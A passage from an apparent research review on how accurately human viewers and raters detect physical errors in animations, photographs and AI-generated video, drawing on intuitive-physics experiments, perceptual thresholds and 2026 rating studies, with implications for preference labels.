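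Proffitt and Kaiser describe the same pattern with a pendulum whose string breaks at the top of its swing. The weight is momentarily at rest there, so it falls straight down. Most people who get this wrong draw a curved path, as though the weight were still moving sideways. But when they watch an animation of their own prediction, they see that it is impossible. Proffitt and Kaiser attribute this to the animation separating swinging from falling, which lets viewers deal with each in turn.

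The bolt puzzle gave a similar result with a real tank. The experimenters could secretly raise or lower the water as the bolt went in, and they asked people to judge whether they had done so. People thought the natural event looked right and the outcome they had predicted looked contrived. Some laughed when the water rushed back up to its old level for such a small bolt.

Viewers also recognise some basic features of falling. According to *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, a falling object looks natural to adults only if it speeds up, and an object dropped from a moving carrier looks natural only if it follows a parabola. Many people who believe that the dropped object falls straight down would therefore reject a clip that showed this. However, checking that a falling object speeds up is a weak test, because it would also speed up in half the Earth's gravity.

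Even children can recognise some wrong collisions. Kaiser and Proffitt (1984), in *The development of sensitivity to causally relevant dynamic information*, showed videotapes of four natural collisions and four that violated conservation of momentum to 20 adults and to children from kindergarten to fourth grade. Gilden reports that the children could tell the two kinds apart. But Gilden and Proffitt object that this work sampled only a small part of the range of possible collisions, and that people's shortcuts happen to give the right answer in much of that range.

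These results suggest that the classic errors will affect preference labels much less than the drawing tasks imply. On paper, up to half of people draw a curved path for a ball leaving a spiral tube, but most people recognise the right path when they see it, so far fewer raters should reward a clip in which the ball curves.

### Where watching does not help

For many other motions, watching gives no advantage. Proffitt and Gilden (1989), in *Understanding natural dynamics*, divide motions by how much a viewer has to take into account. In the simplest motions, only the position of the object's centre of mass over time matters. A dropped wheel falls the same way whatever its shape or mass, if air resistance is negligible. When the wheel rolls down a ramp, how its mass is distributed also matters. Proffitt and Gilden conclude that people can use only one salient kind of information at a time,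 so they judge the drop well and the roll badly.

Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) likewise conclude, in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, that animation improves judgments when only one kind of information matters. The benefit also disappears when the motion is missing or degraded, which could be a problem in clips with heavy blur or low frame rates.

People failed most clearly when judging a spinning satellite. In an experiment that Proffitt and Kaiser describe, people watched an animated satellite open or close its solar panels. Opening the panels moves mass away from the axis, which raises the satellite's moment of inertia $I$. Because $I$ multiplied by the rate of spin $\omega$ must stay constant, doubling $I$ halves the spin. In the same way, skaters slow down when they stretch out their arms. The experimenters showed several outcomes and asked whether each was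 natural or needed an unseen force. When the panels opened, people rejected only the satellites that stopped or reversed. They accepted the correct slowing, two incorrect rates of slowing, a satellite that kept spinning at the same rate, and one that sped up.

Difficulty seeing rotation does not explain this, since Proffitt and Kaiser report that people distinguish rates of spin almost as well as speeds along a line. They suggest that the visual system uses rotation mainly to work out an object's shape and uses the movement of its centre to judge where it is going.

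Expertise does little to improve people's quick judgments of rolling wheels. A thin hoop takes about 15% longer than a solid disc to roll down the same ramp from rest, because more of its mass lies at the rim. Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990), in *Understanding wheel dynamics*, found that undergraduates made serious errors about wheels, both when solving problems and when watching the motion. Bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers had similar misunderstandings. Proffitt and Kaiser report that the teachers could solve the problems with equations if they had time, but that their quick impressions were no better than the students'.

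People also misjudge some simple motions. In Hecht and Bertamini's experiments on throwing, viewers of animations were remarkably tolerant of paths with the wrong shape. For throws at shallow angles, their judgments showed the same false beliefs that people had expressed on paper. Viewers tended to become less tolerant as the ball got further from the thrower. Throws may be hard to judge because the viewer also has to decide when the hand stops pushing.

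In the 1950s the Italian psychologist Paolo Bozzi found that people judge a pendulum's motion most natural when it swings more slowly than it should. Watching the motion does not correct this mistaken expectation. If people have a similar bias about falling objects, some raters would prefer clip B's timing even if the clips had equal picture quality. The experiments on throwing and on objects dropped from a carrier do not test for this bias, because they concern the shape of the path.

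Collisions can create the same problem. In more than a hundred experiments, Albert Michotte showed people moving shapes to find out when one seemed to launch another. *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects* (Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths, 2013) describes the results. A long pause or a wide gap between the shapes removed the impression of a collision, so raters should easily spot an object that moves before anything touches it. But the impression was also weak when the struck shape left faster than the first had arrived. In a real collision, a heavy ball can send a light one away at nearly twice its own speed. A correct clip of this may look to some viewers as though the light ball moved by itself. Michotte asked about causes rather than realism, so the effect on video ratings is uncertain.

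### The same person, right and wrong

Smith and colleagues tested whether people hold false beliefs about motion or only appear to in certain tasks. They gave 35 students three versions of a problem in which a ball falls from a swinging pendulum when the string is cut. In the catching task, the students moved a bucket to where the ball would land. In the releasing task, they chose when to cut the string so that the ball would fall into a fixed bucket. The screen hid the falling ball in both tasks, so the students could not follow it. They then drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum.

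After the researchers excluded three students who often seemed to respond at random, a model based on Newton's laws and uncertain vision fitted the responses in the bucket tasks very well. It described 24 of the remaining 32 students better than any false theory the researchers tried, including impetus. In the drawing task, only 7 of the 32 drew paths that were even roughly correct. The eight students whose bucket responses were better described by a false theory did not draw the paths their theory predicted.

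A second experiment asked 67 students to draw the ball's path on a screen. About half of them had first watched the pendulum swing, which gave them more information about the ball's speed but did not make their drawings more accurate. When the string was cut at the top of the swing, 24% of those who saw only a still picture correctly drew a straight fall, compared with 6% of those who had seen the motion.

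*The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports a similar difference with a real tube, where people were more accurate when catching the ball than when saying where it would go.

Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to what each task requires. A person catching a ball needs to know its exact position, so it is worth imagining the motion in detail. For drawing a path, a rough rule such as "down and to the right" seems good enough. They suggest that judging whether a motion looks natural is more like catching, because the viewer has to keep comparing the object's exact position with where it should be. This last part is a hypothesis, and they call for further work on it.

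If they are right, asking raters whether the ball falls naturally would make them follow its motion more closely than asking which clip is better.

The experiment also measured how similar people's errors were, which affects whether they average out. Students made smaller errors when catching than when drawing, but their errors were more alike. Each student's errors correlated at 0.76 on average with those of the other students in the catching task, compared with 0.29 for the drawings. When catching, most students placed the bucket too close to the middle of the screen.

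### Simulation or rules of thumb

Psychologists disagree about how people reach these judgments. One theory, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Intuitive Physics*, is that people run a mental simulation somewhat like a computer game. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) developed this idea with pictures of stacked blocks in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. Their model repeatedly simulates a tower using approximately correct physics, slightly varying its estimate of the blocks' positions each time, and counts how often the tower falls. Its results were close to people's judgments of how stable the towers looked.

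Sanborn and colleagues apply the same idea to collisions, and argue that people can know the right laws and still make the classic errors because they see speeds imperfectly. Their "noisy Newton" model uses Bayes' rule to work back from what a person sees, $O$, to what may have happened, $S$:

$$p(S \mid O) = \frac{p(O \mid S)\,p(S)}{\sum_{S'} p(O \mid S')\,p(S')}$$

The term $p(O \mid S)$ is the chance of seeing $O$ if $S$ happened, given how unreliable vision is. The term $p(S)$ is how likely $S$ was to begin with, which depends on Newton's laws and on what the person thinks is common. The model compares the weights of two objects by adding up the probabilities of all the cases in which the first is heavier.

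The table of collisions shows how small errors in perceived speed can change the judged mass ratio. In the middle row, the moving ball's speed changes by 12 units and the resting ball's by 8, which gives the correct mass ratio of two-thirds. A viewer who thinks the first ball arrived at 8 and the second left at 10 will conclude that both changed by 10 and that the masses are equal. Random mistakes alone would produce errors in both directions, but combined with shared expectations about what is likely, they can also produce a consistent bias. Sanborn and colleagues show that their model reproduces effects that others had taken as strong evidence that people use rules of thumb, and that it also accounts for the judgments of cause that Michotte studied.

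In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely one event was, or how likely it was to happen together with another. People rated the pair as more likely than the single event. A simulation that counts outcomes should never give this answer, since every run that includes both events also includes the first. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (2021), the same group reports three more experiments that conflict with basic assumptions of the simulation theory.

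Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, asked people to imagine how moving objects would continue to move. The results suggest that people can simulate only one moving object at a time. A viewer can watch several objects at once but may have a clear expectation for only one. In a clip of a shelf collapsing, for example, a rater may know how the largest box should fall but have only a vague idea about the rest.

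The motor object bias is a consistent error under either theory, so the dispute matters less for preference labels than for the choice of remedy. A slow-motion replay should help if the problem is noisy vision, but not if raters apply a false rule to speeds they already see well.

### What to expect from raters

Raters should be good at catching glitches that break basic expectations about objects. *Early knowledge of object motion* describes two of these expectations, continuity and solidity. Continuity means that an object's path has no gaps, so an object that vanishes breaks it. Solidity means that two objects never occupy the same place at once, so a ball that sinks through the floorboards breaks it.

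For other errors, the experiments suggest different outcomes:

| Error in the clip | Likely response from an attentive rater |
|---|---|
| A ball curves after leaving a tube | Most raters reject it, even if they would have drawn the curve |
| An object falls at a constant speed | Most raters reject it |
| Gravity is 10% too weak | Unnoticed error |
| A thrown ball has a slightly wrong path near the hand | Often an unnoticed error or a mistaken expectation |
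| A pendulum swings a little too slowly | Mistaken expectation, so the wrong clip may look better |
| A collision gives objects the wrong speeds for their masses | Depends on whether it fits a rule of thumb |
| A spinning object changes shape but keeps its speed | Unnoticed error or mistaken expectation |

These predictions apply to attentive people. Participants in the laboratory knew which motion to judge and usually saw only one or two plain objects on the screen. A rater sees a full scene, often with a moving camera, and has other reasons to like one clip more than another. The laboratory results are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on how well raters catch these errors in ordinary comparisons. Raters can sometimes do better than the participants did, because the furniture, people and shadows in a realistic scene help them judge size and distance. The experiments also provide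 little evidence about outweighed errors, since participants never had to choose between a correct clip and a prettier but wrong one.

Hiring physicists as raters would probably not help much with spinning and rolling objects if they judge quickly by eye. Proffitt and Kaiser informally tested university physics professors, whose quick answers differed little from those of untrained people. For operators who need to make rapid judgments, Proffitt and Kaiser recommend teaching simple rules for common situations instead of more formal physics. For example, a rater could learn that a spinning skater should slow down when their arms go out. Such a rule doesn't give the exact rate of slowing, which a rater would have to measure.

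## How large an error must be before viewers of animation and photographs notice

Even raters who know how an object should move will miss an error that is small enough. Computer animators have measured how small, because games calculate their physics many times a second and can do less computation wherever players won't notice. In a typical experiment, they put an error of known size into a short animation and ask viewers whether the motion looks natural. Psychologists have run similar experiments with shadows and reflections in pictures. Both tasks resemble a rater's, except that the viewers know there may be an error and usually know where to look.

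### What a detection threshold is

A detection threshold is the size of error that a viewer detects half the time. Experimenters often find it with a staircase method. One staircase starts with correct motion and adds error in large steps until the viewer reports it. The error then shrinks in smaller steps until the viewer stops reporting it, and grows again. After a fixed number of reversals, the experimenter averages the error sizes at the last few reversals. Another staircase starts from an obvious error and works down. The computer mixes trials from several staircases so that viewers can't guess what is coming.

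Some viewers notice errors below the threshold, and some miss errors above it. O’Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, in *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, describe this with a bell-shaped curve. If $x_{50}$ is the threshold, the probability that a viewer accepts an error of size $x$ as natural simplifies to

$$P(\text{accept}) = 2^{-(x/x_{50})^2}$$

An error half the size of the threshold is noticed by 16% of viewers, and one twice the size by 94%. These percentages are approximate because the experimenters measured only the threshold and assumed the shape of the curve relating error size to detection.

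In the earlier example of the two falling balls, the labels favoured the correct clip only if at least 28% of raters noticed the slow fall. On this curve, 28% of raters would notice an error about 69% as large as the threshold.

### Two colliding balls

O'Sullivan and colleagues showed observers a moving ball that struck a stationary one at an angle. They told the observers to imagine the balls in outer space, with equal masses and no gravity or friction. After each collision, observers pressed one button if it looked natural and another if it looked distorted. Each set of experiments had 14 or 15 observers.

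The observers accepted an average delay of 60 milliseconds between the impact and the response, or about one and a half frames of ordinary film. Yeh, Reinman and colleagues (2009), in *Fool Me Twice*, restate several of the other thresholds as numbers:

| Error in the collision | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Balls move too slowly after impact | 40% |
| Balls move too fast after impact | 50% |
| A ball leaves in the wrong direction | 50° one way, 60° the other |
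| A gap remains between the balls when they react | 1 millimetre |

The figures for direction cover both balls together, but observers were much stricter about the ball that had been at rest than about the one that hit it. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that people were watching the struck ball.

Observers accepted larger errors when the balls' paths spread too far apart than when they stayed too close together. A bias towards gravity could not explain why people in Kaiser and Proffitt's earlier experiment with flat discs were more tolerant when the struck disc veered downwards. In that experiment, the moving disc had always hit it from above. When O'Sullivan and colleagues also had the ball strike from below, people became more tolerant of upward errors.

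People also tolerated errors in direction almost twice as large with the shaded, three-dimensional balls as with flat discs. The cause is uncertain because the balls and the screen were also larger, but the more lifelike picture did not make observers stricter.

Observers accepted much larger gaps when the camera pointed almost along the line between the balls, because one ball hid the gap. Raters could likewise overlook a missed contact in a generated video if a hand or another object covers it.

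Errors in spin were harder to judge. Fourteen new observers watched a ball hit a block or a more complicated shape and set it spinning, and they complained about the difficulty more than any other group. They accepted larger errors in spin than in straight-line speed, especially when the object spun too fast. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that a wrong spin would be correct for an object of a different density. Observers could not see density, so they had to keep reminding themselves that the two objects were made of the same material. By contrast, the wrong speeds in the collisions between equal balls would not have been correct for any pair of masses.

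A ball falling at half the Earth's gravity is about 29% too slow at every height. If the 40% threshold for slow collisions also applied to falls, about 30% of viewers would notice the error in clip B, barely more than the 28% needed. Falls are more familiar than collisions in outer space, so the true share could be quite different. Participants in the study by Jörges and colleagues detected smaller differences in gravity, but they knew they had to compare gravity.

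### Jumping figures

Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to the motion of a jumping person and measured how well viewers detected them. Viewers noticed errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration.

With the colliding balls, people had been more tolerant of motion that was too fast. The two experiments altered the motion in different ways, but together they don't support a general rule that faster motion looks better, so a developer can't correct for raters' biases by adjusting every speed in the same direction. The difference between horizontal and vertical errors could matter for falls, because gravity changes only the vertical part of the motion. Raters may penalize a jump that drifts too far forward more than one that hangs in the air for too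 long.

*Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008) found that viewers were more sensitive to some errors in a character's jump when the character looked more human. Seeing the character prepare for the jump may also have helped viewers notice errors. If so, raters could miss more errors in clips that begin with the person already in the air.

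### Shadows and reflections

A photograph can break physical laws even though it has no timing to judge. Light travels in straight lines, so a line drawn from any point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light source. If the scene has one light, all these lines must meet at the same point. Similarly, the lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror must meet at a single vanishing point. Anyone can check a picture against these rules with a ruler.

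In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019), Nightingale, Wade and colleagues showed 102 people computer-generated city scenes with one lamppost highlighted in each, and asked whether its shadow was consistent with the other shadows in the scene. With no time limit, people answered correctly 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Viewers caught 46% of the wrong shadows but also rejected 25% of the correct ones, so some of their catches were probably lucky guesses. A test with only wrong shadows would have made them look better at the task than they were. The same problem affects any study that reports how many flawed clips people reject without also showing them correct ones.

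The experimenters then let people rotate the shadow themselves. Only 51% of the shadows ended up within 10 degrees of the right direction. In another experiment, 114 people scrolled through 11 versions of each scene and tried to pick the one with the correct shadow. They succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

For reflections, accuracy rose with the size of the error. The experimenters measured the error as the average angle between the vanishing point for the altered reflection and the one for the rest of the scene:

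| Average error | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 79 | 50% |
| 2.4° | 120 | 62% |
| 3.5° | 97 | 73% |

The scenes with the two larger error sizes also had a vanishing point closer to the centre of the picture, which may have made the task easier. But these two sets of scenes differed from each other only in the size of the error, so the rise from 62% to 73% between them is good evidence that larger errors are easier to notice.

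Nightingale and colleagues describe earlier work that found a similar pattern. When Farid and Bravo made shadows run in opposite directions, people spotted the fault almost every time, but they performed close to chance when the lights were on the same side of the room. In 2017, Nightingale, Wade and Watson tested people on everyday photographs, half of them altered in one of five ways. Overall, people did little better than chance. They were better at detecting added or removed objects than changes to shadows or geometry, and even when they correctly identified a picture as altered, they often could not say where the change was.

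Video raters will probably have the same difficulty. Many people will notice an object that appears from nowhere, but a rater can look straight at a shadow and miss that its angle is wrong. Some developers ask raters to mark the location of each fault, which may leave out faults that raters sense but can't locate.

### Crowded scenes

Most of these viewers knew which object to watch. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which O'Sullivan and Dingliana found that people missed more faulty collisions when the collisions happened away from where they were looking, or when similar objects were moving nearby. Giving the objects a random spin often hid a bad collision, and sometimes made it look more plausible than the correct one. In those cases, raters would favour the clip with the wrong physics even if the two clips were equally attractive.

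Yeh and colleagues tested how much error could go unnoticed in a busy game scene. They simulated a cannon firing at a walled building with ten human figures inside while two cars crashed into the walls. They then added a random error to every addition, subtraction and multiplication in the physics calculation, and raised the maximum error until the scene visibly broke down. With errors of up to 0.1% in every operation, the researchers still found the scene believable. With larger errors, bricks moved by themselves and human figures flew apart.

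In a simple scene with two balls, the same 0.1% errors changed an object's speed by at most 13%, well within the limits that O'Sullivan and colleagues had found. In the busy scene, the largest change in speed was more than 15-fold, and the largest change in direction was about 150 degrees. These figures exaggerate what viewers could have missed. The largest errors in direction usually lasted a single frame and occurred mainly in bricks that were barely moving. An object that hardly moves can also have a huge percentage error in speed without the error being visible.

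The evidence for viewers' tolerance is also weak, because Yeh and colleagues judged the scenes themselves, by eye and with numerical measures, and did not test other viewers. Their observation that a complicated scene can have more than one believable outcome is more useful. When they changed only the order in which the software solved its equations, objects ended up in visibly different places, yet both versions looked physically correct. Because a collapsing wall has no single right arrangement of bricks to compare with the clip, a rater who can reject a floating brick would still have trouble rejecting one that lands a metre too far away.

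### Comparing liquids with a recording

Splashing water is just as hard to predict in detail, but people judge simulations of it surprisingly well when they can see the real thing. *Perceptual Evaluation of Liquid Simulation Methods* (Um, Hu and Thuerey, 2017) used two experiments that engineers had already filmed. In one, a column of water collapses and rushes down a tank into an obstacle, and in the other, a narrow tank rocks until waves form. The researchers simulated both with several methods and asked crowd workers which of two simulated videos was closer to the recording. Across all their studies, 612 people from 65 countries gave 53,300 answers, which the researchers turned into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

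To check whether people were judging the motion or the picture, the researchers showed the same six simulations of the dam with opaque water and then with transparent water. With the recording on screen, the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.97. When the researchers removed the recording and asked people which video they preferred, the correlation fell to −0.01, so the scores for opaque water no longer predicted the scores for transparent water.

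The scores for transparent water show what changed. FLIP is a simulation method that combines particles with a grid, and SPH uses particles alone. Finer simulations divide the water into more particles, which normally makes them more accurate:

| Simulation | Score with the recording | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| FLIP, coarse | 0 | 1.69 |
| FLIP, medium | 2.05 | 1.71 |
| FLIP, fine | 3.83 | 1.57 |
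| SPH, coarse | 2.87 | 0.82 |
| SPH, medium | 4.60 | 0.42 |
| SPH, fine | 5.33 | 0 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. When people saw the recording of real water, they ranked the finest SPH simulation first and the coarsest FLIP simulation last. The scores imply that more than 99% of people would call the SPH video closer to the real water than the FLIP video. When people didn't see the recording, they ranked the SPH video last, and the scores imply that about 84% would prefer the coarsest FLIP video to it.

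This is strong evidence that ordinary preferences can favour the less accurate motion, but it doesn't show why. Removing the recording also changed the question from which video is closer to real water to which one people prefer. Viewers may have known that the coarse water moved wrongly but liked it anyway because other qualities outweighed the error. Or they may have had the wrong idea of how transparent water moves. Um and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that the complicated light effects gave people a different mental image of the water. Asking people which video looks more realistic, without showing them the recording, would help separate the two explanations.

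Even without the recording, people shown opaque water preferred finer simulations to coarser ones of the same type, though they no longer ranked SPH above FLIP. Scores for glossy and cloudy water were close to those for opaque water, so transparent water was the exception. Scores for the dam and the rocking tank still had a correlation of 0.84 without the recording, compared with 0.97 with it.

A useful recording seems to need similar motion, but not the same container, lighting or camera position. When a film of waves at a seashore replaced the film of the dam, the scores still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones. When the film of the rocking tank was used instead, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

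Splashes strongly influenced the votes, and simulations with few droplets tended to score badly. FLIP's score for the dam rose from 2.28 to 4.18 when the researchers added a neural network that produces extra splashes. The extra splashes may well have made the water more accurate, since ordinary FLIP misses small ones. But a video generator trained on such votes could also learn to add droplets to win comparisons, even if the wave beneath them moves at the wrong speed.

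### Whether votes can recover numerical accuracy

The liquid study measured how close each simulation looked to real water, but it had no independent ranking of the simulations' accuracy. A follow-up, *Spot the Difference* (Um, Hu and colleagues, 2019), used eight sets of simulations whose correct order was already known. Some sets varied in resolution. Others added more and more noise to a rising plume or tilted an aircraft wing further from its original angle. Crowd workers chose which of two still pictures was closer to a reference picture.

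The workers' votes recovered the correct order in all eight sets. Most of the pictures were scientific plots of pressure, density or velocity, which few of the workers could have understood. They did not need to know any physics, because they only had to compare shapes.

For the collapsing dam, human votes ranked the simulations better than standard measurements did. Errors in water height at four points in the tank gave conflicting rankings. Two common formulas for comparing images ranked the finest simulation last for both methods, while the votes ranked it first. People can see that two waves have a similar shape even when the lighting and colours are completely different, whereas the formulas compare the images more literally.

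The votes also revealed differences that individual viewers could barely see. Two of the noise levels in the plume looked almost the same, but the group still put them in the right order. A barely visible difference can still make each viewer slightly more likely to vote correctly, and the random errors average out over many votes.

However, even a large group can't detect a difference that none of its members see. Um and colleagues cut one set of pictures into quarters and checked how often people who saw the same comparison twice gave the same answer. For the two quarters with little detail, they did so only about 52% of the time, close to what random answers would give. For the most informative quarter, they did so 86% of the time.

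These conditions made voting much easier than ordinary preference labelling. The pictures in each set usually differed in only one respect, so an attractive but inaccurate picture had few other advantages, whereas two generated clips can differ in lighting, sharpness and composition as well as motion. Because the pictures were still, the experiment also could not test whether people notice wrong timing.

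A developer could use the same idea by showing raters a real recording next to each pair of generated clips. For the falling ball, the recording would show a real two-metre drop, and raters would choose the clip that moves more like it. They would then see the correct timing and have less reason to choose clip B for its warm light. Finding a suitable recording is easy for a dropped ball, but much harder for the unusual scenes that people often ask video models to make.

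## Studies in which people rate the physics of generated video

The animation experiments used errors of known size in controlled scenes. Generated clips contain unplanned errors, often several at once, in scenes with many other things to look at. In 2026 several research groups asked people to judge the physics of such clips. The results show which errors people report and how much they agree with one another. Most of these studies did not measure the motion itself, so they tell us much less about the errors people miss.

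### How many viewers notice a visible glitch

In *Physion-Eval* (March 2026), 16 untrained viewers judged whether short clips looked physically realistic. Half of the clips were real. The rest came from five generators (Wan 2.2, Kling 2.5, Hailuo 2.3, Veo 3.1 Fast and Sora 2), each given the first frame and a caption of a real video. Some clips showed events from a third-person view, and others showed kitchen work from the cook's point of view.

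The researchers generated versions of 1,500 real videos and kept the 1,121 scenes whose generated versions had clear physical glitches. They removed the sound and made sure that no viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene. Viewers called a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch. They gave more than 12,000 judgments in total.

A suspicious viewer who rejects every clip would catch every glitch, so the researchers also counted how often viewers accepted the real clips. Their measure, Youden's J, is the difference between two acceptance rates:

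$$J = \pi_R - \pi_G$$

Here $\pi_R$ and $\pi_G$ are the shares of real and generated clips, respectively, that viewers judged realistic. J is 100% if viewers accept every real clip and reject every generated one, and zero if they accept both kinds at the same rate.

For Kling 2.5's third-person clips, J was 24.9%, which different pairs of acceptance rates could produce. For example, if viewers accepted 90% of the real clips, they accepted 65.1% of Kling's clips and rejected 34.9%. Some of those rejections would be false alarms, because the same viewers rejected 10% of the real clips. If they raised false alarms at the same rate on Kling's clips, about 28% of viewers would have noticed the glitch.

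By coincidence, 28% is also the share of raters who had to notice the slow fall in clip B before the labels favoured clip A. Both figures depend on assumed numbers, but they suggest that a glitch can be clear to the researchers even when too few raters notice it to decide a comparison.

Because half of the clips were real, J also gives the share of correct answers, which is $(1+J)/2$:

| Generated clips | J | Correct answers |
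|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5, third-person | 24.9% | 62% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, third-person | 35.5% | 68% |
| Kling 2.5, first-person | 48.4% | 74% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, first-person | 58.5% | 79% |

Across the five generators, J ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% for third-person clips and from 48.4% to 61.8% for first-person clips. The researchers suggest that generators do worse on first-person clips because they were trained on less of that kind of video and because the camera moves more.

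The paper also concludes that untrained viewers detect physical glitches reliably. That seems fair for the first-person clips, but less so for the third-person clips, where viewers were right only 62 to 69% of the time and guessing would give 50%. People in the shadow experiment by Nightingale and colleagues were right 61% of the time, a J of about 22%.

The researchers took every generated clip in the test from a scene in which people had already seen a glitch, so J measures how often new viewers see glitches that someone else has seen. If a clip's only fault was a ball falling at half the Earth's gravity, and nobody spotted it during the selection, the clip never reached the viewers. J therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all physical errors people catch. That share is probably lower, since the selection removed the errors that are hardest to see.

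### Where viewers look

In the third-person clips in *Physion-Eval*, viewers were better at catching errors involving moving rigid objects and solids that change shape than errors involving light or heat. In first-person clips, they did best with things being cut, broken or mixed, and worse with friction, heat, and flowing liquids or grains. J was also higher for faster events.

These differences are hard to interpret because J depends both on how bad the glitches are and on how well people see them. The researchers take the higher J for fast events as a sign that generators handle fast events badly, but people may also notice glitches more when events are fast. A low J for light could mean that generators render light well, or that people miss errors in light. The experiments with shadows and reflections favour the second explanation, because people missed many of the known errors in those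 pictures.

People can also miss a glitch because they are looking at something else. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people at the University of Cambridge. The researchers used 40 real clips and 40 matching clips from Veo 3.1, each five seconds long. Half of the scenes came from Physics-IQ, a collection of filmed physics experiments, and half from stock footage of subjects such as wildlife and food. Each person watched 20 clips to describe them, then watched 20 others and said whether each was real or generated.

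The 40 participants gave the right answer 66.4% of the time on average, and 36 of them beat the 50% expected from guessing. They did better on the physics experiments (70.8%) than on the stock footage (62.0%). They mistook about 36% of the generated clips for real and about 31% of the real clips for generated. Subtracting both error rates from 100% gives a J of about 33%, which is within the range that *Physion-Eval* found for third-person clips.

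However, people can tell a generated clip from a real one without noticing any physical error. Shi and colleagues asked 40 people how they decided. Fifteen described a general impression, such as textures that looked artificial, and the other 25 said they looked for specific things that did not fit.

In one generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while a stick elsewhere in the picture turns into two. People who only had to describe the clip watched the balloon burst and then looked at the remains on the table. People checking for signs of AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the sticks. In another clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball gradually turns from green to brown. People who thought this clip was real had looked mostly elsewhere in the picture.

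These two clips are only examples, and the study does not report how often people missed each kind of fault. Shi and colleagues also found that people's eyes paused on significantly more places when they mistook a generated clip for a real one, so inattention alone does not explain these mistakes. People may have kept searching because they had found no fault, while those who found one could stop.

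A rater who only has to pick the better of two clips probably watches more like the people who described the clips, who followed the main event. The 66.4% figure comes from people who were looking for faults, so it may overstate how much such a rater would notice.

A second viewing can help raters. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), people watched every clip twice before answering, and in one example they looked more at the water level the second time. The researchers used the answers to build a realism score for 300 generated clips. Viewers who recognised a clip as generated rated its realism on a scale, and viewers who took it for real counted as giving it the highest score. That rule makes sense for measuring how real a clip looks, but it would be misleading as a measure of physics, because a clip with a physical error would get the highest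 score if everyone took it for real.

### What trained annotators find

For its second part, *Physion-Eval* recruited 90 annotators with science or engineering degrees who had studied physics at university. They completed six training sessions, and the best 38 became senior annotators. Two people examined each clip independently, with slow-motion replay, and a senior annotator settled any disagreement. For every glitch, the annotators recorded the time to a tenth of a second, the type of fault, its severity from 1 to 5, and an explanation. In one clip, for example, they noted that a piece of ice sprayed water for no visible reason and later grew as it melted.

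The annotators found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. Kling 2.5 had the lowest rate for third-person clips, at 73.8%, and Wan 2.2 had the lowest for first-person clips, at 83.5%. The researchers had not selected these clips for visible glitches, so the percentages are closer to a true error rate than any figure from the test with untrained viewers, although they include only errors that a person could see.

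In both first-person and third-person clips, one of the most common faults was an object whose texture or fine detail changed abruptly from frame to frame. Materials that behaved wrongly were also common in third-person clips, and objects that appeared or vanished were common in first-person clips. Errors in gravity, inertia, acceleration or momentum had their own category, but it was not among the most common. Generators may make fewer of these errors, or annotators may notice fewer of them, and only measuring the motion could show which explanation is right.

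In the pair of falling balls, clip A has the right gravity but flickering floorboards. Under these rules, an annotator should record the flicker as a physical glitch, but would record no glitch in clip B unless they noticed that the ball took 0.9 seconds to land. The expert annotation could therefore favour the wrong clip, as the ordinary preference label did.

The study can't show how much the annotators' physics training helped, because the untrained viewers did a different task and had no slow-motion replay. In the earlier tests with spinning and rolling objects, physicists' quick impressions were hardly better than anyone else's. Annotators who can pause, replay and discuss a clip have a better chance of applying what they know, but they still have to notice a glitch before they can explain it.

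### Clips that look right and ignore the prompt

Annotators can also see nothing wrong with a clip because nothing visible is wrong with it. In the robot videos that Milkey and colleagues studied, 34 of the 47 plausible clips ignored the hidden property stated in the prompt. The results for all 119 clips allow a comparison with the implausible ones:

| | Followed the property | Did not follow it |
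|---|---|---|
| Looked plausible | 13 | 34 |
| Looked implausible | 15 | 57 |

Of the 47 plausible clips, 13 (28%) followed the property, compared with 21% of the other clips. A developer who kept only the plausible clips would therefore have done little to select those that obeyed the prompt.

Much of this is due to MAGI 4.5B Distill, the generator that often kept the robot almost still. It had the highest average plausibility, 3.1 out of 4, but completed only 6.7% of its tasks. HunyuanVideo 1.5 completed 72.4% and averaged 2.2 for plausibility. One nearly motionless clip from MAGI received the top plausibility score. The annotator scored it correctly, since a robot that barely moves has few chances to break a physical law. But a reward model trained on such scores could learn to score stillness highly, which would encourage motion collapse.

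The pattern changes when MAGI is excluded. Half of the remaining 26 plausible clips followed the property, compared with at most 15 of the 63 implausible ones, so plausible clips were about twice as likely to be right about something the picture did not show. This weakly supports the idea that visible and hidden errors share causes. However, HunyuanVideo supplied 13 of the 26 plausible clips and 8 of the 13 that followed the property, so the link may reflect little more than one generator being better than the other two at both looking plausible and following the property.

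As a control, the study paired each prompt that had a hidden property with one that had the same picture and task but an ordinary description. Stating the unusual property lowered plausibility by only 0.28 points on the four-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.085). So a rater judging by looks alone would have had little reason to suspect that the clip was supposed to show something unusual.

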